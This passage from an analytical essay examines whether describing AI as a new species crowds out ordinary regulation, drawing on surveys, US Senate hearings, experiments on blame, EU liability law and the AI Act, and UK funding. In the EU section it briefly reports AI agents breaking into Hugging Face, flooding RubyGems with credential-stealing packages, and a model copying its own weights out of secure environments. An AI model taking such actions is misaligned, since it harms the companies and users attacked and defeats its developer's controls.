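| Likelihood | June, US | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May, US and Britain | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
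| Impact | June, US | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the chance of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if the headlines did nothing, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi wrote down 69 hypotheses before they collected their data. Even if all 69 were false, three or four would probably pass that test by luck, so the researchers adjusted the P values upwards.

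Most of the changes are increases, though only the February one is clearly more than chance. The exception is a fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harms in May, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. This fall is the best evidence for distraction in these experiments, but the June experiment didn't reproduce it. June gives the better measurement because more people took part and each rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. However, half of the May participants were British and none of the June participants were, so a real effect in Britain remains possible.

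People also started out more worried about immediate harms than existential ones. In June they rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm and rated that harm as more likely, even those who had just read about catastrophe. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally.

The paper's title goes further than these results. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". That seems to me a fair summary of the effect that reading five headlines in one sitting can have.

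One reason for caution is that by 2024 the control group had already lived through a year of news about extinction, so the experiments measured the effect of a few more headlines and not of the whole debate. The ratings also don't capture the choice that legislators with limited time have to make between the two kinds of harm, because respondents can rate both highly.

Narayanan, who co-wrote the "normal technology" essay, had once believed the distraction argument. When the paper came out, he said publicly that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He didn't think the argument held for policy campaigns either. He said that since President Biden's 2023 executive order, campaigners on AI safety and on AI ethics had often benefited from each other's work, although they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

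### What moves people to act

Concern matters more for regulation if it leads people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2025 survey that asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The survey tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly selected messages and picked the most and least compelling. This format made them choose between messages, which ordinary ratings don't require.

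Messages about jobs performed best, followed by messages about children, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk ranked worst or second worst in most demographic groups, and even among people aged 18 to 24 it ranked fourth of six. The messages about children worked most consistently. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs, but they often thought it was up to them to retrain and rarely connected the issue with politics.

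The method only compares the messages with each other, so some theme has to come last, and a message about extinction might still move more people than no message at all. When a theme has only three messages, the wording of one can also change the theme's score. A single line about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real lowered the score for the mental health theme, which rose to about average without it.

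Trippenbach and colleagues work for campaign and policy organisations, and they worry about extinction themselves. They want campaigners to talk about jobs and children because they hope this will win support for safety testing, independent audits and liability rules, which could also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If talk of catastrophe motivates few people, as their result suggests, it probably can't displace much concern about present harms. But it can't generate much pressure for oversight either, which is a problem for defenders of the species framing.

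Search data suggest something similar. Trippenbach and colleagues report that worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, but stayed very low throughout. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had used a chatbot. Search volume is only a rough measure of concern, because it jumps with the news and few people who want safer products type "AI regulation" into Google.

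Erich Grunewald took a similar approach in 2023, using data on searches, funding and policy, and found little sign that attention to existential risk had reduced attention to current harms. His test is now mostly of historical interest. Attention to almost everything about AI was rising after the release of ChatGPT, so the warnings could have slowed the growth of concern about current harms without reversing it.

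All of this evidence is about public attention and warnings of catastrophe, not descriptions of AI as a species. Public concern also doesn't translate directly into laws or budgets. Trippenbach and colleagues note that when the public ranks an issue low, elites and institutions mostly decide the policy. In a 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, AI ranked below war, climate change and unemployment. Calling AI a species could therefore influence a committee chair even if it had no effect on voters.

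### What senators heard

Research on lawmakers has to rely on what they and their witnesses said. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She sorted passages from 15 hours of testimony by theme, looking for ideas about AI that senators took up from industry witnesses.

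Leach writes that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants, but her own list has 21 witnesses, and industry's share of them is smaller than she suggests. The list classes eight simply as tech industry, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft. Another five are researchers or former employees with past or present ties to the industry. The remaining eight are four academics, three representatives of the media business and New Hampshire's secretary of state. Nobody on the list represented a trade union, a consumer organisation or an agency that enforces consumer law, so the people who deal with injured customers were missing.

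Witnesses often promised enormous benefits. Altman hoped that future tools would help cure cancer and address climate change, but admitted that current systems could not. Senators repeated such hopes without that qualification. Both groups also treated AI as unstoppable. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia and Senator Cory Booker each said that the genie was out of the bottle. Both groups tied AI to American values and to rivalry with China. The head of DeepMedia AI, for example, warned senators against adopting China's state-driven approach.

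Leach argues that these ideas pushed present harms aside, because a cure for cancer seems to outweigh a biased program and there is little point in restraining something unstoppable. If she is right, these ideas crowded out present harms in the hearings independently of the species framing, since a senator can believe in miracle cures and a race with China while thinking of AI as ordinary software.

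The language of ordinary products was useful to companies too. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for specific uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Supporters of sectoral regulation want something similar, but Montgomery presented it as a way to avoid hindering innovation.

At the second hearing, senators heard from Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, computer scientists who fear catastrophe and had signed the open letter calling for a pause. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away but didn't expect a pause. The subcommittee later devoted one hearing to journalism and another to election deepfakes, both present concerns. This is some evidence that alarm about the future had not taken over its agenda, though a hearing on deepfakes does not amount to a bill on liability.

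Leach does not count how often each idea came up, and a search for dominant ideas can miss a rarer one. But she watches for language that makes AI sound alive, and objects even to the word "hallucination" for a chatbot's errors, so she would probably have noticed if senators had often talked about creatures or aliens. The transcripts she studied can't show what executives told senators in private, or which bills the senators' staff decided not to draft.

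### Who gets the blame

If describing AI as a being helps companies escape responsibility, experiments on blame should be able to detect the effect. An early experiment was based on Christie's October 2018 sale of *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait generated by an algorithm, for $432,500. Obvious, the French art collective behind the portrait, told reporters that "an artificial intelligence managed to create art". Obvious kept all the money, although it had apparently adapted code by Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old artist and programmer.

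In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020), some participants read about a human artist who used AI as a tool, and others read about an AI that was itself the artist. Those who read about an AI artist held the human artist less responsible, and held both the AI and the technologist who had created the learning algorithm more responsible. The pattern was the same when participants divided up a payment or a fine. If the same holds for injuries, describing a chatbot as an agent might reduce the blame placed on a clinic that relies on it, but not on its developer. However, a story about art is very different from a lawsuit over an injury, and the technologist in the story was a person, not a company.

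Petersen and Almor (2025) came closer to product liability in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*. They gave 122 students a story about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose dangerous advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, Dr. A.I. was the subject of active verbs, as in "it recommended a dangerous home cure". The other described it as a tool the company had created. The students then rated how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were.

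Petersen and Almor conclude that the agent wording led people to hold the company less responsible. But readers of the agent version rated the company's responsibility slightly higher on average (72 out of 100) than readers of the tool version (69). Petersen and Almor regard averages as uninformative here because many ratings clustered at particular values, such as 50 and 100. The effect appears in a statistical model that includes the students' experience with AI and lets the effect of the wording vary with it (p = 0.036). In such a model, the main figure for wording describes people at one level of experience, not the average reader. The two versions also differ in content as well as grammar, since only the agent version says that Dr. A.I. "made an error". The study is weak evidence that the agent wording helps companies.

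Whether people blame an AI may matter less than how they reassign that blame when the law doesn't recognize it. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as a fake kidnapping scam and an AI system that deleted business data. Participants divided the fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. About 36% blamed the AI in at least one case. The researchers then told all participants that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

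In one case, three participants began by assigning 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One then moved the AI's 15% to the deployer. Another raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and cut the deployer's to 30%. If the loss were $100,000 and the victim's share were deducted from the compensation, the victim would receive $15,000 less under the second revision than under the first.

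In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, some of the AI's share of the blame went to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. That figure includes jurors who scaled up the remaining shares in proportion, as American courts often do when one party can't pay. In 27% of answers, jurors shifted more blame to the victim or the user than proportional scaling would have. The 27% figure is the fairer measure because it doesn't depend on the assumption that the deployer should take on the AI's whole share.

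These results support the worry that blaming a machine can hurt the victim, but they are weaker evidence about the species framing. Jurors' tendency to see everyday AI systems as having minds was only weakly related to how much they blamed the AI, with correlations of 0.11 and 0.12 that were not clearly different from zero. One juror gave the AI 65% of the fault because it had deleted the data without checking with anyone, which is a complaint about what it did. Nguyen and colleagues also had no comparison group of jurors who couldn't blame the AI, so the shares might have been similar anyway.

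They suggest making deployers who fail to take reasonable care liable for the user's share as well as their own. This would help a victim when the user has no money, but it would not restore what the victim loses when jurors increase the victim's own share.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports experiments in which a person and an AI shared responsibility for an error. Participants put more of the responsibility on the person, even when they themselves were that person. This counts against a simple version of the blame channel, but companies may still avoid blame, because the person in these teams is the AI's colleague and not its manufacturer. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls it a "moral crumple zone" when the human nearest to an accident takes the blame for a system that others designed.

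### A test of the species framing itself

None of these experiments called AI a species or an alien. Dr. A.I. is a familiar figure, a doctor who gives bad advice, whereas Harari's aliens are meant to be unfamiliar. A direct test could give readers one of two versions of the same factual description of an AI system, one calling it a new digital species and the other a product that a company makes and sells. Half the readers of each version would also read a warning of catastrophe. Comparing the four groups would separate the effect of the metaphor from the effect of fear.

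The test should require participants to make trade-offs. They could divide a fixed budget between a consumer agency and an office for frontier risks, or vote on a bill that would add duties for frontier developers but override state consumer law. Some should be free to enlarge the budget, because defenders of the framing claim that both kinds of rule can grow together. Others could act as jurors in an injury case, where they could assign fault only to the victim, the user and the companies.

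It would also help to ask readers what kind of mind, if any, they now see in the system. Freire and colleagues distinguish agency, such as planning and self-control, from experience, such as pain, and point out that attributing one doesn't imply attributing the other. Readers who see agency might excuse the company, while those who see experience might start to worry about the AI's welfare.

Such an experiment would have to be large. If the metaphor shifted answers by a tenth of a standard deviation, researchers would need about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1² ≈ 1,570 people for each version, or about 3,140 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the 0.05 significance level. Testing whether a warning of catastrophe changes the metaphor's effect by the same amount would take four times as many people, more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their three experiments combined.

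Legislative staff and agency officials should take the same test because they draft the rules, but far fewer of them would be available. With 400 people per version, researchers could reliably detect only effects at least twice as large, so finding no effect among officials would not rule out a modest one.

If readers of the species version gave less to the consumer agency even without a warning of catastrophe, the metaphor itself would be causing the crowding out. If only the warning reduced the amount they gave, critics would have a case against talk of extinction, but not against calling AI a species.

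## The European Union: electronic persons, product liability and the AI Act

In 2017 European legislators considered giving robots a legal status of their own. Since then they have rewritten product liability to cover software and passed an AI law with separate rules for the most powerful models. If describing AI as a new kind of being weakens ordinary regulation, the EU's resolutions, drafts and stated reasons should contain some sign of it.

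### Robots as electronic persons

The European Parliament usually cannot start a law itself, so in February 2017 it asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose one on robots. Its request, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), opens with Frankenstein's monster and the Golem of Prague but is mainly about who pays when a robot causes harm. Members reasoned that robots could now learn from experience and take "quasi-independent decisions", and that the more autonomous a robot is, the less sense it makes to treat it as a simple tool of its manufacturer, owner or user. They concluded that traditional liability rules would not be enough when a robot decides for itself, because the victim might be unable to identify anyone who is responsible.

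Members' proposed definition of a smart robot included "absence of life in the biological sense", and they wrote that for the time being a human must be responsible. Still, their reasoning resembles the species framing, because they went from claiming that the machine is no longer just a tool to concluding that the law for tools no longer fits.

They asked the Commission to study several options, including compulsory insurance, as for cars, and a fund to pay for uninsured damage. The most controversial option was to make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they caused. Another would have limited the liability of manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who paid into a compensation fund. That option would have protected companies directly, without classifying robots as persons.

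An electronic person can pay only if somebody has given it money. Suppose a delivery robot with its own fund of €300,000 injures a pedestrian whose losses come to €2 million. If only the robot is liable, she recovers 15% of her losses. If the fund holds €2 million instead, she recovers everything, but compulsory insurance for the manufacturer would achieve the same result without creating a new kind of person. The new status therefore matters mainly when the fund is too small, and then the manufacturer gains at the victim's expense.

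Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, organised the opposition. In her call for signatures, *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission* (Nevejans, 2018), she said she had modelled the letter on one by Elon Musk. More than 150 experts in robotics, law, medicine and ethics had signed it by April 2018. *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* (Cuddy, 2018) reports that they called the plan "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" and blamed science fiction and sensational press announcements for distorting people's idea of robots. They also warned that legal personality for robots could breach human rights law. The most important objection here, reported in MIT Technology Review's *Europeans are arguing over whether robots should have rights* (2018), is that the new status would let manufacturers avoid responsibility.

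The number of signatories had grown to 257 by 8 June. RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), written by one of them after a seminar at Utrecht University, explains the decision to sign. One speaker at the seminar had doubted that the EU had the power to create such a status. The signatory found Parliament's definition of autonomy, as the ability to take decisions and carry them out without outside control, too loose to be useful. It could arguably cover the Game of Life, a simple simulation that follows fixed rules, but it could also exclude every robot if being built by somebody counts as outside influence.

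The Commission never proposed electronic persons. Its reply to Parliament, reported in The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics*, pointed to EU laws that already covered robots, such as those on machinery and general product safety. An expert group advising the Commission rejected the idea in November 2019. Some legal scholars thought the group had rejected it too quickly, and *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence* criticises the group's "radical exclusion" of electronic personhood.

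The European Parliament changed its position in October 2020, when members voted by 626 to 25 for its *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020). They now considered legal personality for AI unnecessary, because harm from an AI system nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with it. If a victim can't trace the harm to a particular decision, the law can make the people who create, maintain or control the risk liable instead. Parliament also asked the Commission to revise product liability, consider whether digital content and services should count as products, and treat software developers as producers.

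The idea that robots are more than tools reached a legislature, and less than four years later the same legislature asked for stronger product liability. Electronic personhood was one option among several and does not seem to have taken up much legislative time. The resolution may even have helped ordinary law by getting the Commission to look at gaps in it, though the product liability directive dated from 1985 and the Commission might have revised it anyway.

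### Software becomes a product

The revision became *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which member states must write into national law. Its rules will apply to products that companies first put on the market from 9 December 2026. The original text covered products marketed after 9 December, and the old rules covered only those marketed before that date, so neither would have covered a product launched that day. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* closed the gap by changing "after 9 December" to "after 8 December".

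Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software now counts as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. American judges are still deciding whether software is a product in lawsuits over chatbots. The directive's preamble adds that anyone who develops software, including the provider of an AI system, is a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software.

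The preamble also says that information is not a product, which could complicate claims over chatbots. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's developer could argue that its harmful answer is information too. The injured user could reply that the fault lies in the software, which, unlike a printed column, produces a new answer for each person. The user's argument seems stronger to the extent that the preamble refers to software causing damage "through its execution", but the courts will have to decide.

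### One claim, step by step

Suppose that in January 2027 a Californian company launches an app in Europe that recommends insulin doses and learns from each user's blood-sugar readings. Anna, a self-employed designer with diabetes, subscribes. In March 2028 the app recommends three times her usual dose. She takes it and collapses, breaking her €400 glasses and a €1,500 laptop that she uses only for work. She spends a week in hospital, has €3,000 in medical costs and loses €9,000 in income.

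Anna can sue the company as the manufacturer, and also its authorised representative in the EU if it has one. If the app relied on another developer's language model and a defect in that model caused the bad recommendation, she can probably sue that developer too, as the maker of a defective component. She can claim full compensation from any liable party and leave them to divide the cost among themselves.

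Anna has to prove that the app was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Her dosing records and hospital report should be enough to make the claim plausible, and the court must then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results and update history. The judge can protect trade secrets and can also require the company to present technical material in a form her lawyers can understand.

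If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the app was defective. It also presumes this if Anna shows that the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. A triple dose may well count as an obvious malfunction. Once she establishes the defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if the injury is typical of such a defect, as when an insulin overdose leads to a collapse.

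Even if the company discloses everything, experts may be unable to explain why the app chose that dose. Anna can then ask the court to presume a defect or the causal link on the ground that technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. She still has to show that the defect or link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions with its own evidence.

These rules build on older disputes that did not involve AI. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes a 2015 judgment in which the Court of Justice allowed courts to treat pacemakers from a group with an unusually high failure rate as defective, without proof that a particular patient's device was faulty. In a 2017 vaccine case, the Court allowed courts to rely on serious, specific and consistent presumptions even where scientists had not agreed on the cause.

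The company might argue that the app was safe at launch and learned the dangerous behaviour afterwards. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. But the European Parliament and Council removed that defence for defects in software that the manufacturer still controls, and a manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. Judges must also consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. This leaves manufacturers little room to argue that they aren't liable because the AI changed by itself.

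The company can't avoid liability through its terms of service, or because someone else, such as a nurse who entered a wrong reading, also contributed to the injury. Anna's recoverable losses are €12,400, because the rules exclude property used only for work. The company can still point to her own fault, and if the court decided that she had ignored a clear warning and reduced her compensation by a quarter, she would receive €9,300. She may also get compensation for pain and suffering if her country's law allows it.

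The company's best remaining defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect. It would have to prove this from the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge, so its own ignorance would not be enough. The species framing could matter in court here, because a developer that calls AI mysterious might argue that no test could have revealed the problem. But Anna could use such statements to show that the company knew its system might behave unpredictably and sold it for dosing insulin anyway.

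Anna's chances may depend on where she lives, because member states can restrict this defence. Those that already deny it may keep doing so if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. Any state may also deny it for particular kinds of product if it can justify doing so in the public interest.

They also depend on whether her government has passed the necessary law, because a directive binds governments and does not by itself create duties for private companies. The deadline for passing it is also 9 December 2026, so in early October the member states still had two months left. If Anna's country still had not passed it in 2028, its judges would have to interpret existing law in line with the new rules as far as the wording allowed. If the wording did not allow it, she might have to seek compensation from the state for its delay.

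### The directive that the Commission withdrew

Product liability covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that people do not use for work. It does not cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial loss. Only natural persons can claim, so a company whose systems an AI agent has damaged must rely on other laws. For example, Hugging Face could not use these rules to recover the cost of the July break-in.

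In September 2022 the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive alongside the new product rules, which would have helped with some of these cases. The directive would have given victims easier access to evidence and a lighter burden of proof in fault-based claims for damage caused by an AI system, as EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* notes. In such claims, the victim says that somebody, not necessarily the manufacturer, was careless or broke a legal duty.

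If an employer's screening program rejects a job applicant because of her ethnic origin, she has no claim under the new product rules. EU anti-discrimination law shifts the burden of proof to the employer once she presents facts that suggest discrimination, but those facts may be inside a program she has never seen. The AI Liability Directive could have helped her obtain them. Without it, she depends on her own country's rules of evidence.

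The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. By then it was also trying to simplify EU law to help European companies compete. Opponents had argued that the new product rules and the AI Act made another liability law unnecessary. That argument is reasonable for Anna's insulin claim but not for her job application.

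In 2020 Parliament asked for strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, for anyone operating a high-risk autonomous AI system. The Commission instead proposed only to make fault easier to prove, and then withdrew that proposal. This was a loss for ordinary regulation, but the Commission's stated reason was political deadlock, and there is no sign that it dropped the proposal to make room for rules on catastrophic risk. Calling this crowding out would require evidence that fear of superintelligence contributed to the deadlock, which would be hard to reconcile with a policy of cutting rules to help business.

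### The AI Act and the delay

The AI Act was originally a law about systems with a particular purpose. Companies that make AI for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or operating medical devices, have to manage risks, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. As in other EU product safety law, they have to show that the system meets these requirements before they sell it.

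Legislators added a section on general-purpose models to the Act after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Its strictest duties apply to models with what the Act calls systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones. Developers of these models have to test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. This section resembles frontier-AI law, and it is in the same Act as the product-style rules.

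In July 2026 a package of amendments known as the Omnibus postponed the product-style duties but left the timetable for models alone:

| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into products under other safety laws, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
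| The Commission's powers to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |

The AI Act's rules aimed at catastrophic risk came into force on time, while the rules that would protect job applicants are 16 months late. This pattern is consistent with crowding out.

Missing technical standards are a better explanation for the delay. The European standards bodies had fallen behind schedule on the standards for high-risk systems. The duties for general-purpose models do not depend on those standards. Developers can follow a Code of Practice, which independent experts helped to write and the Commission approved in 2025. The Omnibus delayed the duties for high-risk systems, which had no usable equivalent.

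The code was ready before the standards, but the standards bodies had a much larger task. They had to agree on tests for many kinds of system, usually by consensus among industry representatives, whereas the code deals with a handful of developers. Worry about powerful models may also have drawn the best specialists into writing the code, which would be crowding out through the budgets and expertise channel. Nobody has shown that the standards bodies lost experts in this way, but evidence that they did would considerably strengthen the case for crowding out.

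The standards only partly explain the delay. In November 2025, the Commission proposed starting the duties once the standards and other support were ready, and by the new dates at the latest. The negotiated law instead starts them on those dates, so companies can wait until then even if the standards arrive early. Companies welcome that certainty, and it fits the Commission's other stated aim of making Europe more competitive.

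Industry had made that argument for years. Robotics & Automation News' *Proposed new European laws will cause ‘severe damage’ to industry* reports that four robotics organisations said the Commission's original draft of the AI Act, together with new rules on machinery, would do "severe damage" to small businesses and innovation. That draft had no section on general-purpose models, so they were objecting to product-style regulation itself. In 2023 business leaders made a similar complaint. Their *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission* argued that the draft, as it then stood, would jeopardise Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty, and objected to heavy regulation of foundation models "regardless of their use cases".

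The wish to compete may explain the Commission's choice to delay only the high-risk rules just as well as missing standards do, because the two parts fall on different companies. Most developers of the largest models are American, while many European manufacturers, banks and employers would have to comply with the high-risk rules. Delaying only those rules therefore gives more relief to European business. Neither explanation depends on calling AI a new species.

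Some exaggerated claims about AI did reach the top of the Commission. In a budget speech in May 2025, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, suggested that AI would approach human reasoning as early as the following year. CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims* describes an open letter from researchers who said she was relying on technology executives' promotional claims, which could distort policymaking. They had good reason to object to her sources. But she was predicting how capable AI would become, and did not call it a new kind of being. Nor did the researchers attribute the delay or any other decision to her remark.

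The delay also makes it harder for people like Anna to prove that a product was defective. One way to do so is to show that it broke a mandatory safety rule. Until the high-risk duties begin, she cannot point to a breach of them, although she can still rely on other rules, such as those for medical devices. Victims will therefore lack this help when the new liability rules begin to apply in December 2026. However, the Omnibus also added some protection by banning AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from the same month.

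### Incidents that the definition misses

The section on models has its own weakness, which supports the case for special rules. Developers of models with systemic risk have to report "serious incidents", but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that legislators wrote the definition for AI systems and did not adapt it when they added the section on models. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

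The definition works well for Anna's overdose but badly for the break-in at Hugging Face, one of the most alarming AI incidents of the year. Nobody died, Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure under EU law, and the public record shows no sign of a sufficiently serious breach of fundamental rights. That leaves harm to property, which in this part of the Act seems to mean physical objects. On a literal reading, OpenAI therefore had no duty to report the break-in.

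OpenAI did report it to the AI Office. But it did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. Nor has it said whether it told the AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI thinks uncertainty about the law may partly explain this.

The Commission has tried to close the gap by interpretation. Its guidelines treat serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents, and one example is a model copying its own parameters out of a secure environment. This example implies that a model can carry out a breach as well as be the target of one. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, has a similar provision. Neither text binds the courts, though the guidelines carry weight because the Commission alone enforces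 this part of the Act.

Unreleased models pose another difficulty, because the Act mainly covers models on the EU market. The model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July while the incident was under way, was also involved. That probably brought the incident within the Act, so a useful report had to describe the internal model too. If only internal models had been involved, OpenAI would have had a much stronger argument for not reporting it.

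Most of LawAI's proposals for incident reporting would be familiar to an ordinary product safety authority. LawAI wants the Commission to confirm that the reporting duty covers attacks by models and to clarify when developers must report near misses. It also suggests extending the duty to internal models whose actions have substantial effects in the EU, and protecting developers who report from sanctions, as aviation regulators do.

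Defenders of the species framing can fairly cite this gap, but legislators can fix it by specifying the events they want reported, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or attacking another company's computers. A better definition would not weaken Anna's claim, which depends on different rules enforced by different institutions.

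## Britain: the 2023 safety summit and the sector regulators

The EU put its product-style rules and its rules for the most powerful models into a single Act. Britain passed neither kind of rule. It asked its existing regulators to deal with AI in general and set up a central body to study the most capable models. The regulators and the central body have separate staff and budgets, so Britain is a good place to check whether work on the most capable models draws money and expertise away from ordinary regulation.

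### Five principles and no new law

In March 2023, the government's science and technology department (DSIT) set out its plan for the regulators in a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). Ministers decided not to create a single AI regulator by law, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) explained. They wanted existing regulators to apply five principles covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and people's ability to contest decisions and get redress. For example, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) would apply them in finance and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) in data protection. The government wanted to avoid "heavy-handed legislation which could stifle innovation", according to a press release quoted by National Law Review.

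The white paper came out two months before the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and seven months before the Bletchley Park summit, so worry about superintelligence is unlikely to explain Britain's decision to do without a general AI law.

The plan works best where a regulator already exists. The FCA, for example, supervises banks that use software to turn down loans. A job applicant turned down by an employer's software can take a discrimination complaint to one body and a data complaint to another, but no authority is responsible for recruitment as a whole. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that Britain regulates AI "only incidentally and not well", according to Computer Weekly (2025). He named employment, recruitment and much of the public sector as areas without a regulator.

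### The summit and the letter against it

On 1 and 2 November 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that concentrated on frontier AI. About 150 representatives of governments, companies and universities attended, according to Forrester's *The UK AI Safety Summit Was Both A Success* (2023).

Two days earlier, more than 100 civil society organisations had told Sunak that the summit was a missed opportunity. Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023) says the signatories included human rights groups and trade unions. They called the summit a closed-door event "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" (quoted by UNI Global Union) and complained that the companies building AI systems were also trying to shape the rules. Kate Bell of the Trades Union Congress said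 AI was already influencing who gets hired and fired.

The letter objects to both the agenda and the guest list, which are separate problems. Sunak could have invited the unions to a summit on superintelligence, or held a closed meeting with technology companies about hiring software. The complaint about the guest list is easier to defend, and it also applies to the Senate hearings in Washington, where no union or consumer organisation testified. But the letter is limited as evidence of crowding out, since it shows only that one two-day meeting had a narrow agenda.

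The summit had a more lasting effect through the AI Safety Institute, which the government set up to test advanced models and study their risks. The institute succeeded the Frontier AI Taskforce.

### Comparing the money

Most accounts put the taskforce's initial funding at £100 million. In February 2024 the government announced £10 million for regulators' AI skills (Real World Data Science, *£10m for UK regulators to ‘jumpstart’ AI capabilities*, 2024). At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI (Computer Weekly, 2026). If they had shared the £10 million equally, each would have received at most about £770,000, enough to employ seven or eight specialists for one year at £100,000 each.

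| Announced | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Frontier AI Taskforce | £100 million at first |
| February 2024 | AI skills at existing regulators | £10 million |
| By September 2026 | AI biosecurity, and a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents | £115 million |
| October 2026 | AI Security Institute, the renamed Safety Institute | £120 million extra |
| October 2026 | AI biosecurity | £165 million |
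| October 2026 | A centre that uses AI to find weaknesses in computer systems | £70 million |

Some of the biosecurity money may appear twice in this table. The October figures come from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which also lists money for chip design, local AI projects and research on jobs, but none for regulators' AI skills. The Treasury was promoting a package of investments, so regulators may have received money elsewhere.

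Parliament had noticed the imbalance by February 2024, when a House of Lords committee asked the government to move away from a "narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety" and pay more attention to near-term risks such as disinformation and cyber security. That spring the Commons science committee called the £10 million for regulators "clearly insufficient" and suggested a levy on industry, according to LBC's *AI regulators in UK are ‘under-resourced’, warns science committee chairman*. But the chairman was comparing the regulators with the companies they had to supervise, and didn't blame the institute for the regulators' lack of money.

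The ten-to-one ratio exaggerates the difference. The taskforce was a new body that needed money for everything, whereas the £10 million topped up organisations that already had staff and budgets. An FCA supervisor who asks a bank how its lending software works is regulating AI, but her salary won't appear in any list of AI spending. The costs of the work also differ, because testing a frontier model takes scarce engineers and a lot of computing power, while an investigator looking into a biased hiring program may mainly need the employer's records.

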